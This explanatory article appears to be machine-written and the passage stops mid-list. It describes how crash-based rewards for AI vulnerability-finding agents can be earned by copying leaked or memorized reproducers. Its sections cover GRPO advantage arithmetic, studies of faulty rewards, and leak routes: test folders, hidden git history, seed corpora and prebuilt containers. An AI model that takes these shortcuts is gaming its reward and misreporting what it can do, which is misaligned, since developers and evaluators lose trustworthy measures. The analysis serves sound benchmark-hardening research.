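# Leaked and memorized crashing inputs as shortcuts in training models to find vulnerabilities

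## Crash rewards and the bugs they are built from

A crash reward is a training signal for AI models that look for software vulnerabilities. The model submits an input file, an automatic checker runs a program on it, and the model earns a reward if the program crashes in a way that counts. Developers use these rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training algorithm makes the behaviour behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Crash rewards are practical because a computer can detect the crash, so no human expert has to grade the attempts.

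These tasks usually use known bugs, for which a file that triggers the crash already exists, often on the public internet. A model that obtains this file, or has memorized it from its training data, can collect the reward without analysing any code. How easily this happens depends on where the bugs come from and what the checker tests.

### Fuzzing in three bytes

Most of the bugs come from fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. To fuzz a piece of code, a developer writes a harness, a small program that takes an array of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the code being tested. The documentation for *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer from the LLVM compiler project, includes a toy harness that crashes on purpose when the input begins with `HI!`.

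Guessing three bytes blindly could take up to 256³ (about 16.8 million) tries. libFuzzer needs far fewer because it tracks which parts of the code each input reaches. An input that begins with H gets one comparison further than an input that doesn't, so the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it until a variant begins with HI, then does the same for the third byte. In the documentation's sample run, the last progress line before the crash is numbered 1,832. libFuzzer then saves the three bytes to a file whose name starts with "crash-".

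That file is a reproducer, an input that makes a program show a particular bug. Papers often call it a proof of concept, or PoC. Passing the file back to the same program causes the same crash without any search. LLVM recommends this replay mode for regression tests, which check that old bugs have not returned. Fuzzers can also start from a seed corpus, a collection of sample inputs, such as small PNG, JPG and GIF files for a graphics library.

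The toy program was written to crash, but real memory bugs are often silent. For example, a test in the source code of Pigweed, Google's collection of libraries for embedded devices, has a function that reads one byte past the end of the input if the input starts with FUZ. An ordinary build might keep running with whatever value that byte held. Developers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler inserts around risky operations such as memory accesses. When a check fails, the sanitizer stops the program and prints a report with the type of error (such as "heap-buffer-overflow") and a stack trace, the chain of function calls that led to the failure. The type of a crash and its location in the code make up its crash signature.

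### From a crash report to a reusable bug

Google has run this process at scale since 2016 through OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects. Google's *Architecture* page for OSS-Fuzz describes the steps. A maintainer or volunteer writes the harnesses, OSS-Fuzz builds the project, and a system named ClusterFuzz fuzzes it. When ClusterFuzz finds a bug, it files a report on an issue tracker and copies in the project's owners. The issue becomes public once ClusterFuzz has verified a fix, or 90 days after the report, whichever comes first.

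According to Google's *Fixing a bug* guide, each bug report links to the crashing input, or reproducer, and to the build that it crashed. ClusterFuzz reruns the input daily on the latest build. When the crash stops, ClusterFuzz marks the bug as fixed and links to a range of commits (recorded changes to the code) that should contain the fix.

Knowing the range of commits that contains a fix doesn't identify the commit that made it. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) traces one bug in ImageMagick, an image-processing program. The maintainers fixed it within a day of the report, but OSS-Fuzz recorded the fix at a commit that only edited the project's change log. The actual fix was among 14 commits that touched 83 files. Binary search finds it: build the commit in the middle of the range, run the reproducer, and keep the later half if the program still crashes or the earlier half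 if it doesn't. Fourteen candidates take about four builds. The hard part is getting old commits to build, because ImageMagick depends on 15 components whose interfaces keep changing. *ARVO* chooses the version of each dependency by the date of the commit being tested, and moves to a neighbouring commit if the midpoint still doesn't build.

The ARVO dataset contains 6,138 bugs from 311 projects. For each bug, it includes the reproducer, the fix commit and two ready-made software containers, one with the vulnerable program and one with the fixed program. A single command triggers the crash. On a random sample of 100 OSS-Fuzz bugs, ARVO's tools rebuilt and triggered 81, compared with 37 for OSS-Fuzz's own reproduction tool.

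The records contain errors, some of which matter for rewards. Mei and colleagues estimate that ARVO identifies the right fix 89.4% of the time. Most of the wrong ones hide the crash, for example by editing the harness, but leave the bug in place. OSS-Fuzz's own labels can be worse. It once credited the fix of a buffer overflow to a commit that modified a README file, and the actual fix came nearly two years later. ARVO also does not strictly check that a reproduced crash has the same type and address as the original. Many bugs appear more than once because different fuzzers or harnesses trigger them with different files. ARVO keeps these duplicates, so a single bug can have several reproducers in circulation.

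Even with such flaws, comparable training data is hard to find. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEC-bench*, tried to build similar tasks from CVE records, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, which often lack working reproducers. They began with 38,201 records, narrowed them to 898 candidates with usable sanitizer reports, and ended with 200 verified bugs. OSS-Fuzz bugs come with the crashing input, the harness and the sanitizer settings, which makes tasks easier to build but also means that every task has a stored answer.

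### The CyberGym task

CyberGym, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, uses these records to test AI agents, models that work in a loop with tools such as a command line. It has 1,507 bugs from 188 projects, including 1,368 from ARVO and 139 newer ones that the team collected. In the standard task, the agent receives the source code from just before the fix and a short description of the bug, which a language model has rephrased from the fix's commit message. The agent must produce an input that triggers the bug. It can submit candidates through a script, read the program's output and try again.

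In one solved task, the agent worked out the crashing input itself. It started from a description of the bug, which was that GraphicsMagick, a fork of ImageMagick, did not check whether a "LOOP" block in an MNG image file was at least five bytes long. The agent searched for the function, read the parsing code, and looked at a sample MNG file in the project to learn the format. Its first attempt, with an empty block, did not cause a crash. It then added a single byte of data, and the program read past the end of the block and crashed. The resulting 17-byte file differed from OSS-Fuzz's recorded reproducer only in the last byte. For inputs this small, independent work and copying can produce almost the same file.

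CyberGym can also hand out less or more information, at four levels. The success rates below are for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Level | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The code before the patch, with no description | 3.5% |
| 1 | The code and a description of the bug (the standard task) | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also the stack trace of the recorded reproducer's crash | 13.1% |
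| 3 | Also the patch and the code after it | 17.1% |

Long inputs were especially hard. GPT-4.1 solved 43.5% of the tasks whose recorded reproducer was under ten bytes, but only 5.4% of those between 100 and 1,000 bytes. Length makes no difference to a model that copies the reproducer, so copying helps most on the tasks where honest attempts usually fail.

### Training on the same kind of task

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the October report on the company's newest models, describes reinforcement learning on this kind of problem. The agent receives a project and a target bug and must construct an input that triggers the bug. Xiaomi chose the task partly because many bugs are available. It counts tens of thousands of confirmed OSS-Fuzz bugs, which presumably include crashes without a security label. Cybersecurity makes up only 4% of the reinforcement learning mix, compared with 68% for coding.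 Each training step draws 1,568 prompts and runs 16 rollouts (complete attempts) on each. If the 4% refers to prompts, a step includes roughly 63 vulnerability tasks and 1,000 attempts.

Xiaomi gives the agent the compiled harness, so the agent can run the program under a debugger and inspect memory, while a CyberGym agent can reach the official build only through the submission script. Xiaomi also gives more exact descriptions than CyberGym, using the sanitizer report to state the type of crash and the function in which it must occur. *MiMo-V2.6* criticises CyberGym's descriptions as often too broad, such as "buffer overflow in libxml2", or wrong.

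The larger trained model scored 94.0% on CyberGym and the smaller one 95.1%, after Xiaomi corrected test environments that it considered flawed. The previous generation's larger model scored 40.0%. Because the training tasks and the benchmark both come from OSS-Fuzz, a high score shows that a model handles this kind of bug, but not by itself that the model would do as well on bugs that nobody has recorded.

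Crash checks also shape training without reinforcement learning. *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built tasks from ARVO, other OSS-Fuzz bugs and CVE records, had a stronger model attempt them, and kept the attempts whose final output passed the check. It then trained a weaker model to imitate those attempts, which raised the weaker model's CyberGym score from 29.6% to 58.1%. An attempt that succeeded by copying a known crashing input would also pass the check and enter the training data.

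### Three crash rewards

"The program crashed" can mean several things, and each gives a different reward.

The loosest version is an any-crash reward, which gives credit for every input that triggers a sanitizer. It suits open-ended searches, where nobody knows in advance what the model will find, but fits poorly when the task names a particular bug. As *MiMo-V2.6* points out, large C and C++ projects have dozens of reachable crashes, so a model could ignore the description and submit whichever crash is easiest.

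CyberGym uses a before-and-after reward. It pays only if the input crashes the pre-patch build, compiled just before the fix, and does not crash the post-patch build, compiled just after it. Yang and colleagues write the rule for an input x as

V(x) = 1[CRASH(b⁻, x)] ∧ 1[¬CRASH(b⁺, x)]

where b⁻ is the pre-patch build, b⁺ is the post-patch build, and each bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true. The idea is that if the fix removes the crash, the input must have been exercising the bug that the fix addresses.

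The checker gives a signature reward only if the new crash has the same type and location as the crash in the original sanitizer report. Lee and colleagues had already scored agents this way, requiring the correct vulnerability type at the expected locations. Xiaomi defines the location as the topmost function in the stack trace that belongs to the project itself.

Xiaomi argues against the before-and-after test because it can make two kinds of error. If a patch is incomplete, a correct input may still crash the patched program and receive no reward. If the two builds differ in more than the fix, unrelated changes can alter the result. Xiaomi also rejected language models as judges because their verdicts on the same input varied between runs. Matching two strings always gives the same answer and takes almost no compute, which matters when the check runs thousands of times. String matching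 also means the task description and the reward come from one document, so they can't contradict each other.

Wang and colleagues found the kind of error that worried Xiaomi in about 1% of CyberGym's bugs. They found 759 submitted inputs that still crashed the patched program, and manual inspection traced some of these to 18 incomplete patches. They moved the affected tasks to a later, complete fix. ARVO's error rate of roughly 10% in identifying fixes suggests that the problem is larger in data that has been cleaned less. A wrong verdict also does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because it trains the model in the wrong direction instead of just shifting a score.

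Signature matching can also give wrong verdicts, because a program often crashes somewhere other than where the bug is. According to Mei and colleagues' figures, only about a fifth of patches change the function at the top of the crash's stack trace. The same bug can therefore crash in more than one function, so a genuine reproducer may fail the match. Two different bugs can also crash in the same function with the same error type. Xiaomi's precise descriptions reduce the first problem by telling the agent where the crash has to happen. Signature matching still looks reasonable for training on a described bug, where a stable verdict that takes little compute is worth a few wrong rejections.

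None of these rewards depends on where the input came from. The reproducer that OSS-Fuzz recorded passes all of them almost by definition, because it crashed the old build, the search for the fix ended at a build it no longer crashed, and the signature came from its crash report.

### Discovery, reproduction and retrieval

A model can produce a successful submission through discovery, reproduction or retrieval. Discovery means finding a bug that nobody has pointed out. Reproduction means building an input for a bug that somebody has described, as CyberGym's standard task and Xiaomi's training require. Retrieval means submitting an input that already existed, whether the model found it in a file, looked it up or recalled it.

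Good evidence that a model can discover vulnerabilities has to come from bugs with no recorded crashing input. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 on current versions of 431 projects, without vulnerability descriptions, and it triggered 56 crashes. Manual review confirmed 22 distinct new vulnerabilities. The review was necessary because a crash in the latest version of a program does not prove that the bug is unknown. Mei and colleagues found more than 300 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had marked as fixed although the old reproducer still crashed the newest code. An agent could have submitted one of those reproducers and appeared to have discovered a new bug.

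Retrieval has two sources, and they call for different remedies. Training-data contamination means the model's training data contained the answer to a task. Solution contamination means the model can reach the answer during the attempt, in the environment or over a network. The second term comes from Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They distinguish it from grader gaming, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring, for example by knocking a server over with a flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a specific flaw. Submitting an unrelated crash for an any-crash reward would be grader gaming, but submitting a copied reproducer would not, because it triggers the right crash and the checker works as intended.

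Wang and colleagues tested for memorization by comparing success on bugs from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. Xiaomi removes leaked solutions from its coding environments. A crashing file can also be both leaked and memorized. If a project added the file to its public repository years ago, it may be in both the task's folders and the model's training data, and the crash is the same whichever copy the model used.

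## How a copied input earns the reward and what training reinforces

A rollout can run to hundreds of commands and long stretches of reasoning, but a crash checker receives only the input submitted at the end. If τ stands for the whole rollout and x(τ) for that final input, the reward is

R(τ) = r(x(τ))

Two rollouts that submit the same bytes earn the same reward, even if one took a hundred steps in a debugger and the other ran a single copy command.

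Requiring a stricter match between crashes doesn't stop a copied input from earning the reward. The signature comes from the recorded reproducer, x*, so x* would always match, even if developers required the same full stack trace or the same number of bytes read past the end of a buffer. A stricter match mostly rejects inputs that weren't copied, which may crash in a different function.

Comparing the submission with x* byte by byte would not establish whether it was copied either, since honest work can produce almost the same file, as in the GraphicsMagick case. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found the same ambiguity in code repair. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for patches that pass a project's tests without fixing the bug, and did not show it the real fix. Of the 91 patches that passed, 28 were the real fix anyway. Rajan attributes this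 to small fixes, for which the shortest patch that passes the tests is the fix itself. The tasks are public, so the model may also have remembered some of the fixes, and no one can tell from a patch alone whether it was remembered.

### Which stored files pay

The three crash rewards differ in how many stored files would earn them.

| Reward | What the input must do | Stored files that earn it |
|---|---|---|
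| Any-crash | Crash the pre-patch build | Every file that still crashes the program, whichever bug it triggers |
| Before-and-after | Crash the pre-patch build but not the post-patch build | Reproducers of the target bug, and of any other bug fixed between the two builds |
| Signature | Crash with the recorded type and location | Reproducers of the target bug that crash in the recorded place, and the occasional file for another bug that crashes there in the same way |

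The any-crash reward is by far the easiest to earn with a copied input. If a bug stayed open for a year, its reproducer crashes every build from that year, so one file can earn the reward on every task made from those builds. With few exceptions, a copied file earns the other two rewards only if it triggers the target bug.

The right file isn't much harder to find when fewer files earn the reward. With Xiaomi's compiled harness, an agent can run every file in a test folder and pick the one whose crash report matches the task description. A CyberGym agent can submit the files one by one and read the output.

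### Copying in a group of 16

The training algorithm turns these rewards into changes in the model's behaviour. Xiaomi uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares rollouts on the same task with each other. In its simplest form, each rollout receives an advantage equal to its reward minus the average reward of its group:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

A positive advantage makes the steps of that rollout more likely in future, and a negative advantage makes them less likely.

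Suppose 16 rollouts attempt one task. Two copy a stored reproducer, one works out the input honestly, and 13 fail. The mean reward is 3/16, or 0.1875. Subtracting the mean gives each success an advantage of +0.8125 and each failure −0.1875. The two copies receive +1.625 in total, twice as much as the honest solution.

The comparison is worse for honest work when all the honest rollouts are counted together. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so the other rollouts together lose what the copies gain. If the 13 failures were all honest attempts, the 14 honest rollouts receive a total advantage of −1.625, even though one succeeded. If copying or analysing depended on one early decision, training would push that decision towards copying.

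The size of the effect depends on how many rollouts copy:

| Copies | Honest successes | Failures | Advantage of each success | Total push towards copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 | 0.9375 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 13 | 0.8125 | 1.625 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 0.4375 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 3 | 0.1875 | 2.25 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training pushes the model toward copying most strongly when about half the group copies. If all 16 rollouts copy, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a sampler that discards such groups, along with groups in which every rollout fails. A leak that the model always exploits therefore wastes computing time and removes a task from training, but it does less harm than one the model exploits only some of the time, which training teaches it to copy. A model that copies in all 16 rollouts will usually have copied in only some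 rollouts earlier in training.

The problem is worse on tasks that are too hard for any of the 16 rollouts in a group to solve honestly. If all of them fail, the sampler drops the group, but if one finds the stored file and copies it, the group stays in the batch and copying is the only behaviour with a positive advantage.

Other forms of the algorithm change the numbers but not the ratio between copying and honest work. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. In the example, this gives every success an advantage of +2.08. Without the two copies, the honest solution would have received +3.87, so the leak cuts its advantage almost in half. Gupta and Joshi also note that GRPO raises the probability of whatever the checker accepts,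 including mistakes.

The two-to-one ratio is a count of rollouts, and the comparison is less clear in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Xiaomi's formula weights every token in a group equally, so a long honest rollout contributes more terms to the update than a short copy. But those terms are spread over thousands of small decisions, while the copy's terms fall on a few. A length penalty can shift the advantage back towards copying. Xiaomi deducts reward from successful rollouts that are much longer than a reference length, which it derives from the group's successful rollouts. If most of those are copies, they set the reference length, and the honest solution may lose reward for being longer. The penalty applies only above a minimum success rate, so it might not affect a group with three successes.

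The example treats every success alike because the checker does. On coding tasks, Xiaomi resets the reward of confirmed copies to zero before computing advantages, but this requires evidence of copying in the rollout itself.

### Experiments with leaky rewards

There is no direct evidence on copied crash inputs. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of training with faulty checkers on agent tasks of any kind. The closest experiments use arithmetic and short programs to test what happens when a checker rewards work it should reject. A developer who wanted the model to find the crashing input itself would see rewarding a copied reproducer as the same kind of error.

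Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 using deliberately faulty checkers. One checker accepted any answer that was roughly right. By about step 50 nearly every rollout earned the reward, which left almost no differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with a correct checker. Training had arrived at the case in the last row of the table above.

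Another version accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic, reaching 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the word was "python", the model wrote code that was never run and made up the code's output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

Egashira and colleagues trace the difference to two factors: how often the rewarded behaviour appears before training, and whether it tends to accompany correct work. Rare behaviours that accompanied wrong answers faded because correct answers also earned the reward and replaced them. This suggests that a leak might do little damage if the model seldom finds it and can learn the task honestly. But the arithmetic models started out with about 20% correct answers. On a vulnerability task that the model almost never solves, honest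 solutions would rarely earn the reward, so they would compete little with copying. An agent may also come across a reproducer without any inclination to cheat, because looking through sample files is a normal part of the work, as in the GraphicsMagick case.

Switching to a correct checker at every tenth step largely repaired the runs that had stalled, but preventing a collapse required a correct checker at every second step. In most cases the model kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. By analogy, mixing clean tasks with leaky ones might preserve a model's ability to analyse code without removing its habit of looking for stored answers.

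Those errors were artificial, whereas *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied a checker with natural gaps. The main comparison was preregistered, meaning that its design and criteria were fixed before the data were collected. The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. In one arm, a program earned the reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and 400 training steps.

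The weak tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the strong tests. On 292 tasks kept out of training, the two arms differed by only 0.20 points, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75, well below the preregistered limit of 1.5. Some of the extra reward did go to incorrect programs. An audit of all 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones found that 47.6% were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests.

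The same imbalance as in the 16-rollout example appeared in Zhang's data. In 11.9% of groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the stronger tests, so those programs received all the positive advantage. The share was 13.7% and 13.9% in two other model families. Even so, it did not grow over 400 steps, or over 800 steps in the other two families, although a modest rise in one of those two could have gone undetected.

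Zhang's explanation is that training selected mistakes the models already made and taught no new exploit. Untrained models produced the same wrong outputs, and on the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from each other. Copying a reproducer differs because one short routine (list the test files, run them, submit the one that crashes) could work on many tasks. The result is good evidence that scattered checker errors do little harm to small models in short runs, but weak evidence that the same is true of a shortcut that a model can reuse.

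Reusable shortcuts have produced worse results. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite the program that tested them. Two of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to overwrite the program, and their real performance levelled off. Six models first learned by imitating recorded attempts, only 1.2% of which contained the cheat. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.

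That matters for pipelines such as CyberFactory, in which a weaker model imitates attempts that passed a crash check. If the three successes in the 16-rollout example went into that pipeline's training data, two would teach copying. Coding data filtered by tests also contains attempts that passed without solving the problem. Rajan examined 873 test-passing attempts from a dataset used to train an open coding agent, and a language model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. Rajan did not test how those attempts affected the trained agent.

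### Drawing out memorized answers

A model can also submit a reproducer it memorized in earlier training. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes this more likely, and they have studied the question mostly in mathematics.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with rewards for correct answers. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2.

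Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far an update can move the probability of a token. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping acts on it equally at both ends. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which is out of reach because probabilities can't exceed 1. Only the lower limit applies to it, so random updates push its probability up on balance, and the model becomes more likely to produce what it was already likely to produce.

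The two teams disagreed about what the model was already likely to produce. Shao and colleagues pointed to a habit of reasoning in Python code without running it, which rose from 65% of answers to more than 90%. Wu and colleagues pointed instead to memorization. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Both models scored zero on LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems.

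Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Accurate rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance. They concluded that the random-reward gains on MATH-500 came mainly from the model recalling leaked problems and answers.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of recall inside the trained model. On MATH-500, training with incorrect rewards made Qwen more confident in the known answers but worse at predicting the full text, including the problems. Llama and OLMo did not show this pattern. The team could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular units in the network, which is stronger evidence for recall than the scores alone.

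Several papers dispute parts of this account. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers with official or standardized evaluations and found discrepancies that would make some gains look larger than they were. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only brought the model up to the score it could already reach without the standard chat formatting. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random-reward training on meaningless tokens had sharply different effects depending on whether a mathematics instruction came with them, so the effect of the training depends on more than remembered problems. Gupta and Joshi treat the cause as an open question.

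The dispute matters less for crash rewards, because both sides accept that training can amplify something the model already had, even when the reward carries no information. A crash reward does carry information, and it directly favours recall, because a correctly remembered reproducer earns full credit every time. It is harder to tell whether models remember crashing files well enough to reproduce them. Evidence from mathematics can't settle this, because mathematical answers are short and often appear next to the problem in ordinary text.

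Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) ran a more controlled experiment, with ordinary rewards and deliberate contamination, in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*. They continued the training of models with up to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens of text. For half of the models, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of two test sets, one of mathematics and one of code. The contaminated models scored much higher at first, but their advantage had almost vanished by the end of the 25 billion tokens. They then trained both groups further on separate, clean problems, using either imitation or GRPO. In nearly all cases the contaminated models again scored higher, by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points.

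Part of that gain was real improvement, since after GRPO the contaminated models also did better on related tests they had never seen. After imitation training, they gained almost only on the leaked tests. The margins are small and the error bars leave out variation between training runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But the pattern suggests that memorized reproducers could resurface after reinforcement learning even if a developer tested for them beforehand and found none.

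Testing a model after training may not reveal that it memorized answers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that standard detection methods could at first identify models that had learned benchmark answers through imitation. Further training with GRPO weakened the signals those methods rely on, although the models had not forgotten the answers.

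## Reproducers stored in a project's own files

A model can find a reproducer in the project's own files without having memorized it. Developers deliberately keep old crashing inputs, and they usually add each one when they fix the bug. A training task that starts from the code just before the fix should therefore not contain the reproducer. But developers may have added the file earlier, or the task may include material from after the fix.

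### Why projects keep crashing inputs

Projects keep crashing inputs mainly for regression testing. Google's *Ideal integration with OSS-Fuzz* recommends keeping the seed corpus under version control and regularly adding inputs that "(used to) trigger bugs". A project can then replay the whole corpus as a regression test, preferably in a build with sanitizers.

For an agent, such a corpus is a folder of files in the format the harness expects, some of which have crashed the program before. Reading them isn't cheating in itself, since fuzzers also start from old reproducers. Training can allow for this by rewarding only crashes that the stored files don't already cause.

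Bitcoin Core, the main software of the Bitcoin network, automatically replays its corpus of stored inputs. *Pruning large/slow inputs?* (2023), by Bitcoin Core developer fanquake, quotes a log of the test server running a harness over a folder of these inputs under Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors. Some harnesses took more than half an hour to finish. The corpus is in a separate repository, so a copy of the main project alone would not include it.

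Other developers rewrite a crashing input as ordinary test code. addisoncrump (2023), in *fuzz_regex_match was not rolled back before merge*, warned developers of Rust's regular-expression library that changing how a harness reads its input could make the stored files less useful. One developer replied that old inputs mattered little for catching returning bugs, because the test suite already received separate regression tests. Such a test would typically contain the text that caused the failure, but not the bytes that the harness needs. A model would have to convert the text into those bytes, which is much less work than finding the bug.

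Build tools also support keeping reproducers in a project's files. Pigweed's code host has a rule for Google's Bazel build system that runs fuzz harnesses as regression tests. A change to FuzzTest, a Google fuzzing framework, on the same host shows a function that organizes crashing inputs using a regression folder and a list of crashes grouped by signature.

The stored file may differ from the one in the task builder's records. According to Chromium's *Reproducing Crashes from ClusterFuzz*, a typical crash report offers two files, the original input and a smaller one that triggers the same crash. A project could store either.

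### Files that arrive before the fix

Suppose OSS-Fuzz reports a bug in March and attaches the reproducer. In April, a maintainer commits the fix and adds the reproducer as a test in the same commit. The task builder uses the parent commit, the one just before the fix, as the pre-patch code. A clean copy of the parent does not contain the answer because the test file had not yet been added.

Some developers remove this protection by committing a failing test before they write the fix. The fix's parent commit then includes the reproducer, probably in a test folder and under a name that mentions the bug. The binary search that locates the fix won't reveal this, because adding a test file doesn't affect the crash.

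The longer a bug goes unfixed, the more time developers have to add its reproducer to the project's files. Mei and colleagues describe a buffer overflow in libheif, an image library, whose fix OSS-Fuzz wrongly credited to a README change. They point out that OSS-Fuzz's report directed attackers to the reproducer while the bug stayed open for around two years. A task built from the real fix would start from code at the end of that period. libheif's developers had plenty of time to store the reproducer by then, but whether they did is unknown.

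Many bugs are also older than the fuzzing that finds them. For *BugOss*, a benchmark of 20 bugs with their full history, Kim and Hong tried to trace OSS-Fuzz reports back to the commit that introduced each bug. They dropped 622 of the 725 reports that reached this step because the crash already occurred in the earliest version they could fuzz. Reproducers for such bugs trigger the crash in an especially long run of versions.

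Incomplete fixes can also leave a working reproducer in the project's files, but less reliably. Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) note in *Magma*, a fuzzing benchmark, that a fix may be spread over several commits because the first one missed some edge cases. If the first commit adds a test and the task starts from the code just before the last commit, the model has the test file. That file has usually stopped crashing the program, since the first fix handled that exact input, but it may need only a small edit to cause a crash. It is a complete answer only if the first fix didn't work for it either, as with the supposedly fixed bugs that Mei and colleagues found.

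If a builder moves a task to a later, complete fix, as Wang and colleagues did, but keeps the original pre-patch code, the task gains no new test files. Moving the starting code forward as well adds every test committed between the two fixes.

A stored file can also trigger a bug other than the one it was saved for. Developers who test without a sanitizer may not notice, because the test still passes. The file then stays in the project and crashes the sanitizer build used to compute the reward. Running regression tests with sanitizers, as Google advises, would catch many of these cases, though different sanitizers detect different errors.

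Mei and colleagues found many such overlaps when they tried to put 177 old bugs back into a single version of ghostpdl, the code behind the Ghostscript document interpreter, and succeeded with 45. In 63 of the other cases, a shallower bug crashed the program before the reproducer could reach the intended one. A reward for any crash would count those 63 files as successes even though they trigger the wrong bug. The experiment put unusually many bugs into one version, so the overlap in a normal project is probably smaller.

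Duplicate reports of a bug add more files that trigger it. In ARVO, 1,550 of the 6,138 entries share a fix with another entry. Kim and Hong found more than one known triggering input for 6 of their 20 bugs, including 49 for a buffer overflow in the download tool curl. If curl's own files had included any of those 49 before the fix, they would have leaked the answer.

### Files that come from after the fix

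The other routes bring later material into a task whose code has the correct date.

Git, the version control system that most of these projects use, stores commits in a hidden folder. If a builder copies the whole repository and then switches to the pre-patch commit, the visible files return to their state before the fix, but the hidden folder still contains the later commits. An agent can find the commit that fixed the bug and extract its test file with a few commands. It can also read the fix, which would help even if the project never stored the reproducer.

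A seed corpus can also leak a bug's reproducer if the build downloads a version from after the fix. Each OSS-Fuzz project has a setup file for building its image, the packaged environment in which the program runs. The file downloads dependencies and other resources, and a download command that doesn't specify a version fetches the newest one. An image built in 2026 for a bug fixed in 2019 could therefore contain seven years of later additions to the corpus, including the reproducer for that bug.

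OSS-Fuzz's reproduction tool returns the main project to the vulnerable commit but leaves its dependencies at their current versions, so a corpus kept in its own repository would also stay current. ARVO selects versions by date, which can work for a Git repository but not for a file that its owner keeps replacing at the same address. For example, developers following Chromium's guide download a corpus backup named latest.zip. Mei and colleagues also class corpora as non-core resources, which the program doesn't need in order to compile. A corpus with the wrong date therefore wouldn't break the build, so nobody would have a reason to check it.

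Corpora change enough for this to matter. In 8 of the 20 *BugOss* cases, the corpus changed between the bug's introduction and its fix. The corpus for aspell, a spelling checker, grew from 2 files to 60. Kim and Hong didn't compare the corpus at the time of the fix with today's version, and this leak depends on that difference.

The agent can also receive the corpus along with the compiled program. Trail of Bits, a security company, shows an OSS-Fuzz run for the chat program irssi that automatically picks up a file named irssi-fuzz_seed_corpus.zip. A developer who gives the agent the build's whole output folder, instead of only the harness, may include such an archive by accident. Any setup that lets the agent debug a compiled harness, as Xiaomi's does, has this risk.

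The most direct leak is a ready-made image. Under Mei and colleagues' instructions for ARVO, a user reproduces a crash by starting the vulnerable image and running the command "arvo", without supplying an input file. The reproducer must therefore come with the image. This helps researchers check bugs, but it also gives an agent working inside the image both the answer and a command that tests it. Rebuilding the source code at the right date wouldn't remove the reproducer, because it was never part of the source code.

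An agent kept out of the program's container image cannot read reproducers stored there. The UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives the agent its own container, without internet access. The vulnerable and fixed programs run in two other containers on a private network, and a fourth container passes submissions to them. The agent can see what its input does but cannot browse the files stored with the program.

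### Developer tests in CyberGym-E2E

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 920 bugs from 139 projects. An agent must find a vulnerability, build an input that triggers it and write a patch. To make the task realistic, the agent works in the environment where the project is built, so the files in that environment matter more than they would if the agent worked outside it.

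The construction pipeline has four steps:

1. Binary search finds the commit that stops the reproducer from working. The team drops bugs whose commit message is uninformative or covers several unrelated issues, which removes about half and leaves about 1,400.
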